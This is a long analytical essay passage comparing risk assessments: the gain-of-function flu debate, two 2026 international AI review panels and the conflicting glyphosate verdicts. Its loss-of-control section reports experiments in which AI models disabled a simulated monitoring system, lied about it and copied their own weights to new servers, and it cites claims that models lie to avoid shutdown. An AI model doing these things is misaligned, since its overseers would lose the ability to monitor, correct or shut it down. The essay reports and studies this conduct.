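The safeguards can also fail together. Antiviral drugs and quarantine both depend on someone noticing that a worker has been exposed. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and those workers are as infectious as anybody else, Fouchier's two factors of 100 would together reduce the risk by a factor of about ten, not 10,000. Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed to three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in which staff moved dangerous material out of secure laboratories because they believed it was harmless. The safety cabinets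 in those laboratories couldn't protect people in the laboratories that received it.

An AI developer could make the same mistake by calculating that if three safeguards each stop 99% of attempts at misuse, only one attempt in a million succeeds. This is true only if an attempt that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than others to get past the next. A lab could test this by attacking all three at once.

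In *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, Lynn Klotz (2015) of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compared Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million per laboratory-year with the 0.2% rate from American records. He also multiplied the risk by 300 to cover 30 laboratories working for ten years. In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) answered that only a handful of laboratories did such work, all with strict safety practices, and that the CDC incidents had infected nobody. He complained that Klotz had not said how the numbers should change to reflect the safeguards in Rotterdam.

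He did concede that his factor of 10 for better safety was an assumption that needed more analysis, that vaccines weren't readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures couldn't stop someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the building.

Fouchier was right that the average laboratory is a poor guide to the safest one, and Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that an assessment should take some account of this. But his final figure isn't credible. He reached it by multiplying several large factors that nobody had measured, as if the safeguards worked independently of one another. Better accident records would bring the two sides' estimates only a little closer, because they mostly disagreed about how much the safeguards helped.

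### When the estimate itself may be wrong

A reader who finds Fouchier's argument convincing still shouldn't believe that the risk is one in 33 billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why, using fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth as their test case. A calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe if the argument behind it is sound. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

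$$P(X) = P(A)\,P(X\mid A) + P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A).$$

The first term covers the case where the argument is right, and the second covers the case where it's wrong. In one example, a report estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the report is flawed and, if it is flawed, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The reader should then put the probability at just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

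Fouchier's figure is about $3\times10^{-11}$ a year. Suppose his argument has only a 1% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong the risk is 0.01% a year, the lowest figure that Lipsitch and Inglesby gave. Then

$$P(X) = (0.99)(3\times10^{-11}) + (0.01)(0.0001) \approx 0.000001.$$

The risk is therefore about one in a million a year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if more safeguards had lowered his figure to one in 33 trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. Only more confidence in the argument, or evidence that the risk is low even if the argument fails, could lower the total much.

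Retraction rates are one way to judge how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even 1% seems too low an error rate for a chain of eight factors that other experts dispute. If the chance of error were 10%, the risk would be one in 100,000 a year.

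"Probing the Improbable" divides the possible errors in a risk estimate into those of theory, model and calculation. Fouchier's arithmetic is correct, but his model treats safeguards that can fail together as independent. Lipsitch and Inglesby's article contains a calculation error. As first published, it says that a pandemic could kill between 2 million and 1.4 billion people, although its lowest inputs give about 17 million deaths. The error doesn't affect their probability of a pandemic, but two careful authors and a journal missed it before publication.

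Doubt about an argument can raise a near-zero risk estimate much more than it can lower it, because the estimate has almost no room to fall. If there is an even chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby are wrong and the true risk is zero, their estimate only halves.

The formula could still make almost any risk look serious if somebody chose a high enough value for $P(X\mid\neg A)$. For laboratory accidents, 0.01% isn't arbitrary, because workers catch infections and flu spreads. Nobody has similar records for an AI catastrophe. People who disagree about that risk would probably also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is if a reassuring report turns out to be wrong.

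A second argument can help if it would fail for different reasons. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 0.01%, which would lower the risk in the example to about one in 100 million. But two teams that rely on the same accident records aren't fully independent. A lab that wanted people to believe a very low estimate would do better to pay a second team to use different methods than to add another safeguard to its own calculation.

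### What Gryphon could measure

Both sides had left the question of how much the safeguards helped to the official assessment. Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, summarised Gryphon's eight months of work for NSABB. His team had used numerical models for accidents and, in part, for deliberate misuse. They had assessed the benefits separately, mostly in words.

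The assessment estimated how much riskier it was to work with a modified virus than with the natural strain. Gryphon couldn't estimate the absolute risk of a pandemic because nobody had collected the necessary data on laboratory safety. Without that estimate, the assessment didn't settle the dispute.

A relative estimate is useful for deciding which experiments deserve the most attention. Gryphon found that the added risk varied greatly between experiments, and that making a virus more transmissible was among the changes that added the most. A relative estimate is also a fair answer to one of Fouchier's complaints, that many arguments against gain-of-function research apply equally to natural pathogens, because comparing a modified pathogen with its natural counterpart shows how much risk the modification adds.

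But a ratio isn't enough to decide whether the research is worth doing. Suppose a modification makes a pandemic ten times as likely. If the risk with the natural strain is one in a billion a year, the risk with the modified strain is one in 100 million, and quite a small benefit might justify the research. If the risk with the natural strain is one in a thousand, the risk with the modified strain is one in a hundred, and hardly any experiment could be worth that. Gryphon's ratio would be ten in both cases. Jones's thresholds for extinction risk wouldn't help, because they apply to absolute probabilities.

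The ratio also depends on the natural strain chosen for comparison. In February 2016 Casagrande discussed using the strain behind the 1918 flu pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. A modified virus will usually look less alarming next to that strain than next to ordinary seasonal flu. AI evaluators also have to choose a baseline when they compare a new model with an earlier one. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, comparing each one only with its predecessor could hide a large total increase in danger.

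The report's length made it hard to criticise. In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015) says he had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so he read only the chapter on accidents closely. He then used Gryphon's numbers to calculate his own estimate of the probability of a pandemic. If an assessor leaves out the figure people most want, someone else will probably calculate it, and readers may not know which assumptions are the assessor's.

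Gryphon did at least have to defend its methods in public. It had presented them to NSABB in September 2015, in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015), which set out the same three parts. At the January meeting, the board put up for discussion whether the assumptions were sound and whether Gryphon had overstated or understated any risk or benefit (NSABB, *All Session I Presentations*, 2016).

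### Numerical risks beside verbal benefits

Putting numbers on the risks but not on the benefits can lead readers to give too much weight to either one. An estimate of expected deaths may look more solid than a paragraph about better surveillance, even if the estimate rests on guesses. Or readers may imagine the benefits to be as large as they like, since there is no figure to check against evidence.

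A rough calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Fouchier points out that natural flu pandemics have come about every 30 years, which is a chance of roughly 3.3% a year. If gain-of-function research prevented one in every hundred of them, it would lower that chance by about 0.033 percentage points. Lipsitch and Inglesby put the yearly chance that a single laboratory causes a pandemic at 0.01% to 0.1%. Assuming for simplicity that a laboratory pandemic would be as deadly as a natural one, the benefit of one laboratory would outweigh its risk at the low end of their range but not at the high end. If it took five laboratories to achieve the same benefit, the research would do more harm than good even at the low end.

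Someone therefore needed to estimate whether the research would prevent one pandemic in a thousand, one in a hundred or one in ten, which is very hard. Lipsitch and Inglesby note that nobody has ever identified a pandemic strain in advance, so there are no past successes to count. Gryphon may have been wise not to invent a precise figure, but it could have asked experts for a range and published their reasons. Critics could then have attacked these as they attacked Fouchier's factors.

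Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that the risks of dangerous flu experiments should be weighed against the benefit they add over safer research, not their total benefit, however well estimated. If the same money spent on safer flu research would prevent nearly as many pandemics, only the difference counts in the experiments' favor. They make the same point about unexpected discoveries, which safer research can also produce. Selgelid traces this reasoning to codes of research ethics, under which scientists may run a risk only if they can't get the same benefit more safely.

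The same test would reduce some of the benefits claimed for AI. If a new model helps find a drug that an existing model would have found a year later, the new model's benefit is one year of earlier treatment. That could still save many lives, but a lab that credited the new model with every life the drug ever saved would greatly overstate the benefit.

Assumptions about the risks can also change the estimated benefits. Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets probably spread less well among people, which makes an escape less dangerous. But scientists had justified the experiments partly as a way to recognise natural viruses that threaten people. Lipsitch and Inglesby consider a case in which only a quarter of the altered viruses would be dangerous to humans. That would cut their risk estimate to a quarter, a level they still consider very high. But three out of four warnings based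 on the experiments would be false alarms and could draw attention away from more dangerous strains. A team that modelled the risks could easily miss this connection if a separate team wrote about the benefits.

### From the assessment to policy

NSABB (2016) used Gryphon's results to draft its recommendations, which the board met to finalise on 24 May. It concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need extra oversight. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, it advised the government to end the funding pause once a system for reviewing such studies was in place. The government ended the pause in December 2017, more than three years after it began.

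The new framework covered attempts to enhance pathogens that were likely to spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. It did not cover natural pathogens, however dangerous. Reviewers had to judge whether the potential benefits of a proposed experiment justified its risks, and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework set no numerical threshold for either judgement. Officials therefore had to weigh risks against benefits, which Gryphon had not done, and they did so one proposal at a time.

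The public could read Gryphon's thousand-page assessment but learned little about how those officials reached their conclusions. Without published reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers used the assessment. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, called for the government to publish its reviews in advance and for senior officials to approve the experiments.

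In May 2025, after Covid had made laboratory leaks a major political issue, President Trump signed an executive order that again suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research. The suspension was to last until a new oversight policy was ready. Gryphon had never said what level of risk should stop the research or what benefit would justify resuming it, so its report was little help to either side in the debate over the second pause.

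## Two scientific panels on AI with different mandates

Gryphon studied both risks and benefits because its client asked it to. In 2026 two groups of scientists reviewed the research on AI for the world's governments. One had a mandate to cover risks, and the other to cover both risks and opportunities.

Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, started the first review. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern machine learning, chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February and covers "emerging risks", meaning risks from the most capable general-purpose systems.

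The second review is the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body of 40 experts. The report, released on 1 July, covers AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Bengio also chairs this panel, with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

### Who writes the reports and who comments on them

A team of more than 30 writers had full discretion over the text of the Safety Report, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for it. Governments nominate an advisory panel, which gives technical feedback. The report names 29 countries that nominated members, including Britain, China, India and Saudi Arabia but not the United States. The European Union, the OECD and the UN also nominated members.

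Nominating an adviser doesn't amount to endorsing the findings, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. British and Indian ministers came closer to endorsing it by writing forewords. Britain's AI Security Institute runs part of the secretariat, and the rest works at Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec.

Governments have more say over who sits on the UN panel. The UN General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025, through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Three UN bodies then reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, the Secretary-General recommended 40, and the Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments. According to UN Press, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States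 and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

The two groups also have different working rules.

| | Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | Lists the affiliations of writers and advisers | Members disclose conflicts and promise to take no instructions from governments or anyone else |
| Sources | Research published before December 2025, including company documents | Existing research, including preprints, company documents and some news reports |
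| Comments on drafts | Government nominees, civil society groups and 18 companies reviewed a draft | Members had full discretion, with wider consultation of outside experts to follow publication |
| Disagreement | Describes opposing views and cites work on each side | Claims "broad consensus", with no member expected to endorse every point |

The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* describes the disclosure rule for members of the UN panel. Disclosure and a promise of independence help against pressure from an employer or a government, but they don't remove a person's existing commitments. Bengio, for example, founded the nonprofit LawZero to develop AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. The Safety Report includes such "non-agentic" AI among several promising ways to keep systems under control. It also lists his LawZero affiliation on its first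 page, so a careful reader can notice the connection.

The companies that reviewed the Safety Report include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can catch mistakes that outsiders would miss, but they also have an interest in softer wording. The writers accepted comments where they thought it appropriate. An evaluation lab could publish each comment next to the reply so that readers can judge such decisions.

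Neither group tests AI systems, so both depend on what others publish. The UN panel notes that even government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk beside references to companies' own documents, such as those for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so readers can at least see where the evidence comes from. The two groups admitted similar kinds of evidence, so their mandates probably explain more of the difference between their reports than their rules on which studies to admit, though such rules can reverse a conclusion, as they did for the weedkiller glyphosate.

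### What each mandate leaves out

The Safety Report's two editions are the clearest evidence that a mandate matters. The first, in January 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. The second dropped these subjects, partly to avoid duplicating the UN panel's work. Because the chair was the same and only a year had passed, a reader unaware of the change in scope might think these problems had become less serious.

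The second edition gives benefits one paragraph of its summary. Elsewhere, benefits often appear as a step towards a harm. In a section on risks to jobs, for instance, Bengio and colleagues report that AI raises productivity by 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces.

The UN panel covers far more subjects, but the General Assembly barred it from military ones. The panel interprets this as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies wherever the military is involved. It therefore can't assess some of the deadliest possible uses of AI, even though its mandate is to assess AI's risks in general. It does discuss biological attacks by private groups, mainly to say that the size of the risk is poorly understood.

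### Loss of control

Bengio and colleagues spend eight pages on loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They argue that this requires a system that has the necessary abilities, tends to use them against people's wishes, and operates in a setting that gives it the opportunity.

They describe an experiment in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some of the models disabled a simulated monitoring system and made false statements about it when confronted. In another experiment, a model copied what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But current models also lose track of long tasks and can't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. The writers conclude that current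 systems lack the abilities to cause a loss of control, though these abilities are improving. They cite some experts who find human extinction plausible and others who don't.

The UN panel discusses loss of control in one paragraph and a few sentences elsewhere. It warns that the risk "grows significantly" as systems gain more freedom to act, and that current oversight can't manage it. It doesn't define loss of control, mention that current systems lack some of the abilities it would require, or report that some experts think a catastrophe is implausible. The UN panel, which has the broader mandate, therefore sounds more certain than the other panel, although it offers much less evidence.

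The panel's paragraph on loss of control cites no studies, though newer evidence might justify the extra confidence. The panel wrote after Anthropic's Mythos model had found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, and skill at hacking could help a system escape control. Elsewhere the panel cites a 2024 survey for its claim that models lie and cheat to avoid shutdown. It cites a 2015 paper for its claim that reliable methods of control remain underdeveloped, but that paper can't show what methods existed in 2026.

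Lack of space seems a more likely explanation. The panel had three months to cover everything from farming to child safety, and a sentence about dissenting experts is easy to cut. A lab mandated to cover both risks and benefits would need enough staff and time to examine each risk as closely as a specialised body does.

### Medical benefits

The UN panel says much more about medicine. It reports that AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and that this saved thousands of patients from blindness because an existing care network could treat the people identified by the screening. The panel also describes an AI assistant in a national health app that made the right diagnosis for 93% of patients at first contact, compared with 85% for a foreign product.

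The panel includes medical harms as well. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

Bengio and colleagues mention that AI is already useful in healthcare, but they give more detail about a harm. In one study, after several months of working with AI, doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

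Even the UN panel's evidence is weaker than it looks. For the claim about blindness, the panel cites one study of an algorithm's performance and another of how clinics used such a system. A test's accuracy doesn't show how many patients would have gone blind without it, since doctors would have diagnosed some of them anyway. The panel's summary also credits automated laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery. In the body of the report, the tenfold increase is in the amount of data they produce, which doesn't necessarily mean ten times as many discoveries.

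The panel also does not estimate how far advanced AI might lower death rates or how likely that is, both of which Jones and Bostrom needed for their calculations. The medical benefits it describes mostly exist already, while the catastrophic risks are mostly in the future.

### Whether the UN panel weighs the two sides

The panel promises a "balanced" analysis, meaning one that judges evidence without undue optimism or pessimism. That is a good rule for assessing evidence, but the panel doesn't weigh AI's risks against its benefits. It gives no probability of catastrophe and no common unit for comparing a catastrophe with better healthcare, and it doesn't say whether the risks or the benefits are larger.

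The panel's lists of benefits and risks would be hard to weigh against each other anyway, because they often describe different kinds of AI. The panel finds the most reliable gains in systems built for a single task, such as eye screening. It associates loss of control with general-purpose agents, which can plan and act on their own. A government could restrict the agents and keep the eye screening, so the benefits of eye screening can't justify the risks of the agents.

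The panel does describe one study that measured a benefit and a harm in the same unit. Nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye practised maths, some of them with AI. An ordinary chatbot improved their practice results by 48%, and a tutoring system that gave guided hints by 127%. But when researchers tested the students later, those who had relied on the ordinary chatbot underperformed. Both effects are differences in maths scores, so comparing them doesn't require a theory of the value of life. The study doesn't help with comparing a benefit such as better maths lessons to a harm such as human extinction.

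The panel's mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. This may have discouraged the panel from weighing AI's risks against its benefits, though it could have shown the balance under several sets of values, as Jones did.

In practice the panel sometimes does prescribe. It writes that the shift to AI agents "demands action". UN News (2026) reports that at the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait". Readers therefore got an assessment and a call to act, but no comparison of the risks and benefits. Bengio and colleagues state the trade-off more plainly, despite their narrower mandate. They note that restricting AI in critical settings may reduce its benefits, while allowing it may increase the risk if safeguards fail.

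### The evidence dilemma

Guterres was taking a side in what both groups call the "evidence dilemma", a term the UN panel credits to the Safety Report. AI is changing faster than researchers can measure its effects, so governments that act early may adopt useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for firm evidence may act too late.

A simple model shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose there is a probability $p$ that some use of AI is dangerous, and that it would do harm $H$ if nobody restricted it. Restricting it costs $C$, which includes the benefits people lose. A government that acts now pays $C$ whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits for conclusive evidence pays $C$ only if the danger is real, but by then a fraction $h$ of the harm has already happened. Waiting is better if

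$$p(C+hH) < C, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad h < \frac{(1-p)C}{pH}.$$

If $p$ is 10%, $C$ is 20 and $H$ is 1,000, the government should wait if less than 18% of the harm would occur before the evidence arrives. If $H$ is 10,000, the limit falls to 1.8%.

Job losses usually build up over years, so officials may see them in employment data while most of the harm is still avoidable. But in a sudden loss of control, the first conclusive evidence could be the catastrophe itself, which would make $h$ close to 1. Bengio and colleagues think the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, but judging from the model, it also depends on how much harm comes before the evidence and whether anyone can reverse that harm.

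Somebody could misuse the dilemma to justify acting on any fear, by treating the lack of evidence as a reason to hurry. The formula gives some protection, because a small enough $p$ or a large enough $C$ still favours waiting. Estimating $C$ requires evidence about benefits, so a government can't decide whether to wait from a report on risks alone.

An evaluation lab could reduce $h$ by finding signs of danger sooner. In his foreword to the Safety Report, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw also points to "if-then" commitments, in which a developer agrees in advance what it will do if a test gives a certain result. Such commitments save time after the test, though people still have to agree on which result should trigger action.

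### Too slow, too political or too similar

AI may advance too quickly for annual reports to keep up. The UN panel cites CyberGym, a benchmark in which AI agents reproduce known software flaws, where the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, on subjects such as child safety, the environment and whether AI rules work. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027.

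But working faster can mean more mistakes. In its summary, the panel claims that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, while the body of its report gives roughly 60%, for the United States only, compared with 1940. Outside reviewers might have caught these discrepancies, but the panel put off wider consultation until after publication. A lab could update its test results every month and still take longer to judge what they mean.

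The American government's objection is political. According to Inquirer Plus, its delegate said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", and warned of influence from authoritarian regimes. She also complained that the selection of members wasn't transparent. *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, attributes Ukraine's abstention to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions.

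The panel can reply that its members serve as individuals and that governments don't control its text. Two of the members, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are listed under the United States. The reply addresses the fear of government editing better than the complaint about selection, because a government can influence a panel by getting people it favors onto it. American opposition is also a practical problem, because the panel can't make American developers share their data, and it estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters.

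Another worry is that one outlook dominates both groups. Bengio, who chairs one and co-chairs the other, has long warned that AI could be catastrophic. Two members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were also senior advisers to the Safety Report, which the panel cites repeatedly. Agreement between the two groups is therefore much weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

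The Safety Report did include people with other views. Sayash Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani, two of STABL's three founders, helped write it. The third, Arvind Narayanan, and the economist Daron Acemoglu were senior advisers. Its section on loss of control is also more cautious than a critic of Bengio might expect. But a list of contributors doesn't show what they disagreed about. Neither report gives the number of experts on each side of the argument over loss of control, or the probabilities they would assign. Signed dissents would make it easier to tell whether the sceptics had changed the text.

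A second report can be useful even when it shares authors with the first. The UN panel reports a roughly 15% relative fall in employment among young Americans in jobs exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. It takes this as evidence that different national institutions produce different outcomes. But Bengio and colleagues cite studies that found no effect on overall employment in either country, and others that found declines among young workers. The panel may therefore have mistaken a difference between age groups for a difference between countries.

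## Glyphosate and the choice of which studies to admit

The two AI panels read similar evidence under different mandates, but the agencies that assessed glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, differed in both their mandates and the studies they used. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded later that year that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) called it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessment.

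All three considered studies of people, tumours in rats and mice, and tests for genetic damage. IARC judged the evidence that glyphosate causes cancer to be limited in people but sufficient in animals. It also found strong evidence that glyphosate can damage DNA, which can lead to cancer.

### Hazard and risk

IARC assesses hazard, which is whether something can cause cancer at all, whatever the exposure. The EPA assesses risk, which is how likely and how large the harm is under expected conditions. IARC explains in its report that it identifies hazards "even when risks are very low at current exposure levels" because new uses could raise the exposure. Bayer, which owns Roundup, quotes the report on its website.

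IARC could therefore be right to call glyphosate a hazard even if the EPA is also right to reassure shoppers. A disputed analysis from 2019 found that the people most exposed to glyphosate had a 41% higher risk of non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer most often linked to it. About 2% of Americans get this cancer in their lifetime. If glyphosate causes the increase, a heavy user's risk would be about 2.8%, while someone who only eats traces of it in food might face no measurable increase.

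The epidemiologist Geoffrey Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, objects to hazard assessment itself, complaining that IARC counts evidence of possible harm even when it is irrelevant to the doses people actually get. IARC's categories also describe the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger, so processed meat and tobacco are both in the top category. But an assessment of typical exposure can miss the people in most danger. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, points out that the EPA concentrated on residues in food, although a leaking backpack sprayer can soak a worker for hours.

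The difference between hazard and risk doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though. EFSA also considered whether glyphosate was a hazard and decided that it probably wasn't. According to *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent*, participants in a workshop on the case concluded that the different mandates were not among the main causes of the disagreement, and put more weight on how the agencies read the animal studies.

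Scientists can check whether tumours become more common as the dose rises (a trend test) or compare each dosed group with undosed animals (a pairwise test). The EPA's guidelines treat a significant result in either test as enough to rule out chance. But the EPA and EFSA discounted some positive trends partly because the pairwise tests weren't significant.

Suppose each test detects a real effect 60% of the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. If the tests were independent, requiring both to be positive would catch 36% of real effects, with a false alarm rate of 0.25%. Accepting a positive result from either test would catch 84%, but the false alarm rate would rise to almost 10%. In practice the gaps are smaller because both tests use the same animals. Still, two agencies with identical studies could disagree because one worries more about missing a cancer and the other about false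 alarms.

### Published and company studies

Companies that sell pesticides have to submit safety tests to regulators but usually don't publish them. IARC relies mostly on published research. Benbrook, an agricultural economist, counted the tests for genetic damage that the EPA and IARC cited, and separated the tests that companies had commissioned from the published ones.

| Substance tested | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
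|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 52 | 1 (2%) | 52 | 35 (67%) |
| Finished weedkillers | 43 | 0 (0%) | 65 | 49 (75%) |
| AMPA, a breakdown product | 0 | – | 5 | 5 (100%) |
| All | 95 | 1 (1%) | 122 | 89 (73%) |

IARC's main tables contained 118 tests, of which 83 were positive. The EPA cited only 51 of them and gave little weight to the 24 of those that used finished weedkillers.

The gap between company and published results remains when we exclude the type of test companies used most. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, a cheap method that almost never gives a positive result for glyphosate. The EPA requires only one such test for an active ingredient, but companies ran 51, partly because several firms had to support their own products. Without the bacterial tests, 1 of 44 company tests was positive, compared with 88 of 115 published ones. For one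 method that both groups used often, which looks for chromosome damage in live mammals, the figures were 1 of 29 and 10 of 20.

Scientists and journals may also prefer positive results. Benbrook's table includes 33 negative published tests. If researchers had left three more negative tests unpublished for each of these, the actual share of positive tests would be 89 out of 221, or 40%, which is much lower than 73% but still far above 1%. Companies may have unreported results too, and nobody knows how many.

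Part of the gap comes from how scientists label results. Benbrook counts a test as positive if any dose produced a significant response that the EPA or IARC accepted. Company scientists sometimes saw a response but called the test negative because they thought the dose was excessive or had harmed the cells in some other way. This reasoning can be sound or a convenient excuse, and an outsider needs the full report to tell which.

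Funding alone does not explain the EPA's selection either. Of IARC's 118 tests, 64 used fish, plants or other non-mammals. The EPA cited 11 of these, but 40 of the 54 that used mammals or human cells. A regulator who thought tests on non-mammals were poor evidence of risks to people would have left out many of the same studies, whoever had funded them.

Benbrook had an interest in the outcome. He disclosed that he had been an expert witness since 2016 for people suing over Roundup, and he says their lawyers had no role in the paper. Readers can check his counts, because he took them from the agencies' tables and published his worksheets, but his explanation of the disagreement deserves more caution. Despite his work for the plaintiffs, he does concede that IARC would probably not have reached its verdict under limits like the EPA's.

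Regulators have answers to his argument, and gave some of them before he published it. The EPA said it put more weight on tests in live animals than on tests in cells, and that the only positive results in live animals came at doses too high to matter for people. Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017), in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*, defend the European assessment on similar grounds. They add that European regulators had the companies' full reports on a larger set of rat and mouse studies, while IARC used other agencies' summaries. IARC's rule therefore left it with less information than the European regulators had.

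Regulators also prefer studies that follow Good Laboratory Practice, a set of rules for documenting tests. *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* argues that this preference leads them to discount sound academic work that doesn't follow the rules. Careful records make it harder to fake a result, but they can't show that the company chose a test that could find the problem.

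### The chemical and the product

People spray glyphosate only in commercial weedkillers, which also contain surfactants, detergent-like chemicals that help the glyphosate get into leaves. IARC gave considerable weight to studies of these products, while the EPA based its conclusion mostly on studies of pure glyphosate. Benbrook says all the companies' long-term animal studies also used pure glyphosate.

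In one laboratory study he cites, pure glyphosate damaged the DNA of human blood cells at 250 micromoles per litre, but a Roundup product did so at 5. A test of the ingredient therefore can't show that the product is safe. The product isn't necessarily 50 times as dangerous to a farmer, though, because surfactants easily harm cells in a dish. *Glyphosate Use, Toxicity and Occurrence in Food* suggests that the genetic damage may come from a surfactant called POEA. If so, the EPA could be right about glyphosate and farmers could still be at risk from Roundup.

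### Criticism of IARC

The largest source of human evidence is the Agricultural Health Study, which has followed American farmers and pesticide applicators since the 1990s. Before IARC met, the study's scientists had published only early results on glyphosate. De Roos, Svec and colleagues (2005) summarised these in *Glyphosate Results Revisited* as showing no link with cancer overall and a possible link with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer.

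Aaron Blair, one of the study's scientists, chaired IARC's panel. In 2017 Reuters reported that he had known of newer, unpublished data that showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He had testified in a Roundup lawsuit that the data would have lowered IARC's estimate of the risk. IARC replied that it considers only published research. The results were published later that year, covered more than 54,000 applicators, and again showed no link with the disease.

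Under IARC's usual rules, a chemical with sufficient animal evidence but inadequate human evidence is classed as "possibly" carcinogenic, one category below "probably". The new data might have moved glyphosate down to "possibly", although IARC can keep the higher category if the evidence on mechanisms is strong enough. A rule that protects an assessor from unchecked company claims can also exclude a large government study.

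The new data didn't end the argument either. The 2019 analysis combined the study with others and focused on the most heavily exposed people. Balter, in *Does the most widely used herbicide on the planet cause human cancer?*, reports that the analysis found a "compelling link" with non-Hodgkin lymphoma. EPA (2020) noted that it used the same six human studies as the agency's own evaluation. Here the agency and its critics disagreed over how to combine the studies, not over which ones to admit.

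Critics also questioned the outside ties of IARC's advisers. Christopher Portier, a statistician who advised the panel but had no vote, signed a consulting agreement within days of the announcement with lawyers for cancer patients. He has denied that this work influenced his advice. A future client can create a conflict of interest as a current employer can, but disclosure forms filled out at the start of a meeting won't reveal it.

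### The retracted review

In 2000, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro published a review which found that glyphosate posed no health risk to people. Regulators and scientists cited it for 25 years. In a 2015 email quoted by California Insider, an employee of Monsanto, then the maker of Roundup, proposed that the company write a new paper and that outside experts "just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that this was how Monsanto had handled the 2000 review.

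Litigation made the ghostwriting public in 2017, but the journal didn't retract the review until late 2025. According to U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*, the editor wrote that the review's conclusions were "based solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto" and that it ignored other long-term studies available at the time. Nestle (2026), a food policy scholar, lists further grounds for the retraction, including possible undisclosed payments to the authors. She also points to an analysis by Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, who found that most people who cited the review after 2017 still did so without a caveat.

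Peer review therefore doesn't separate independent evidence from company evidence. An agency that admitted only published papers could have admitted this review, and with it Monsanto's private account of studies that readers couldn't inspect.

The retraction doesn't show that the underlying studies were false. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the journal should reverse the retraction. The EPA told The New Lede that its next assessment won't rely on the review. But dropping a review of company studies makes little difference if an agency still relies on the studies themselves.

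### The position in 2026

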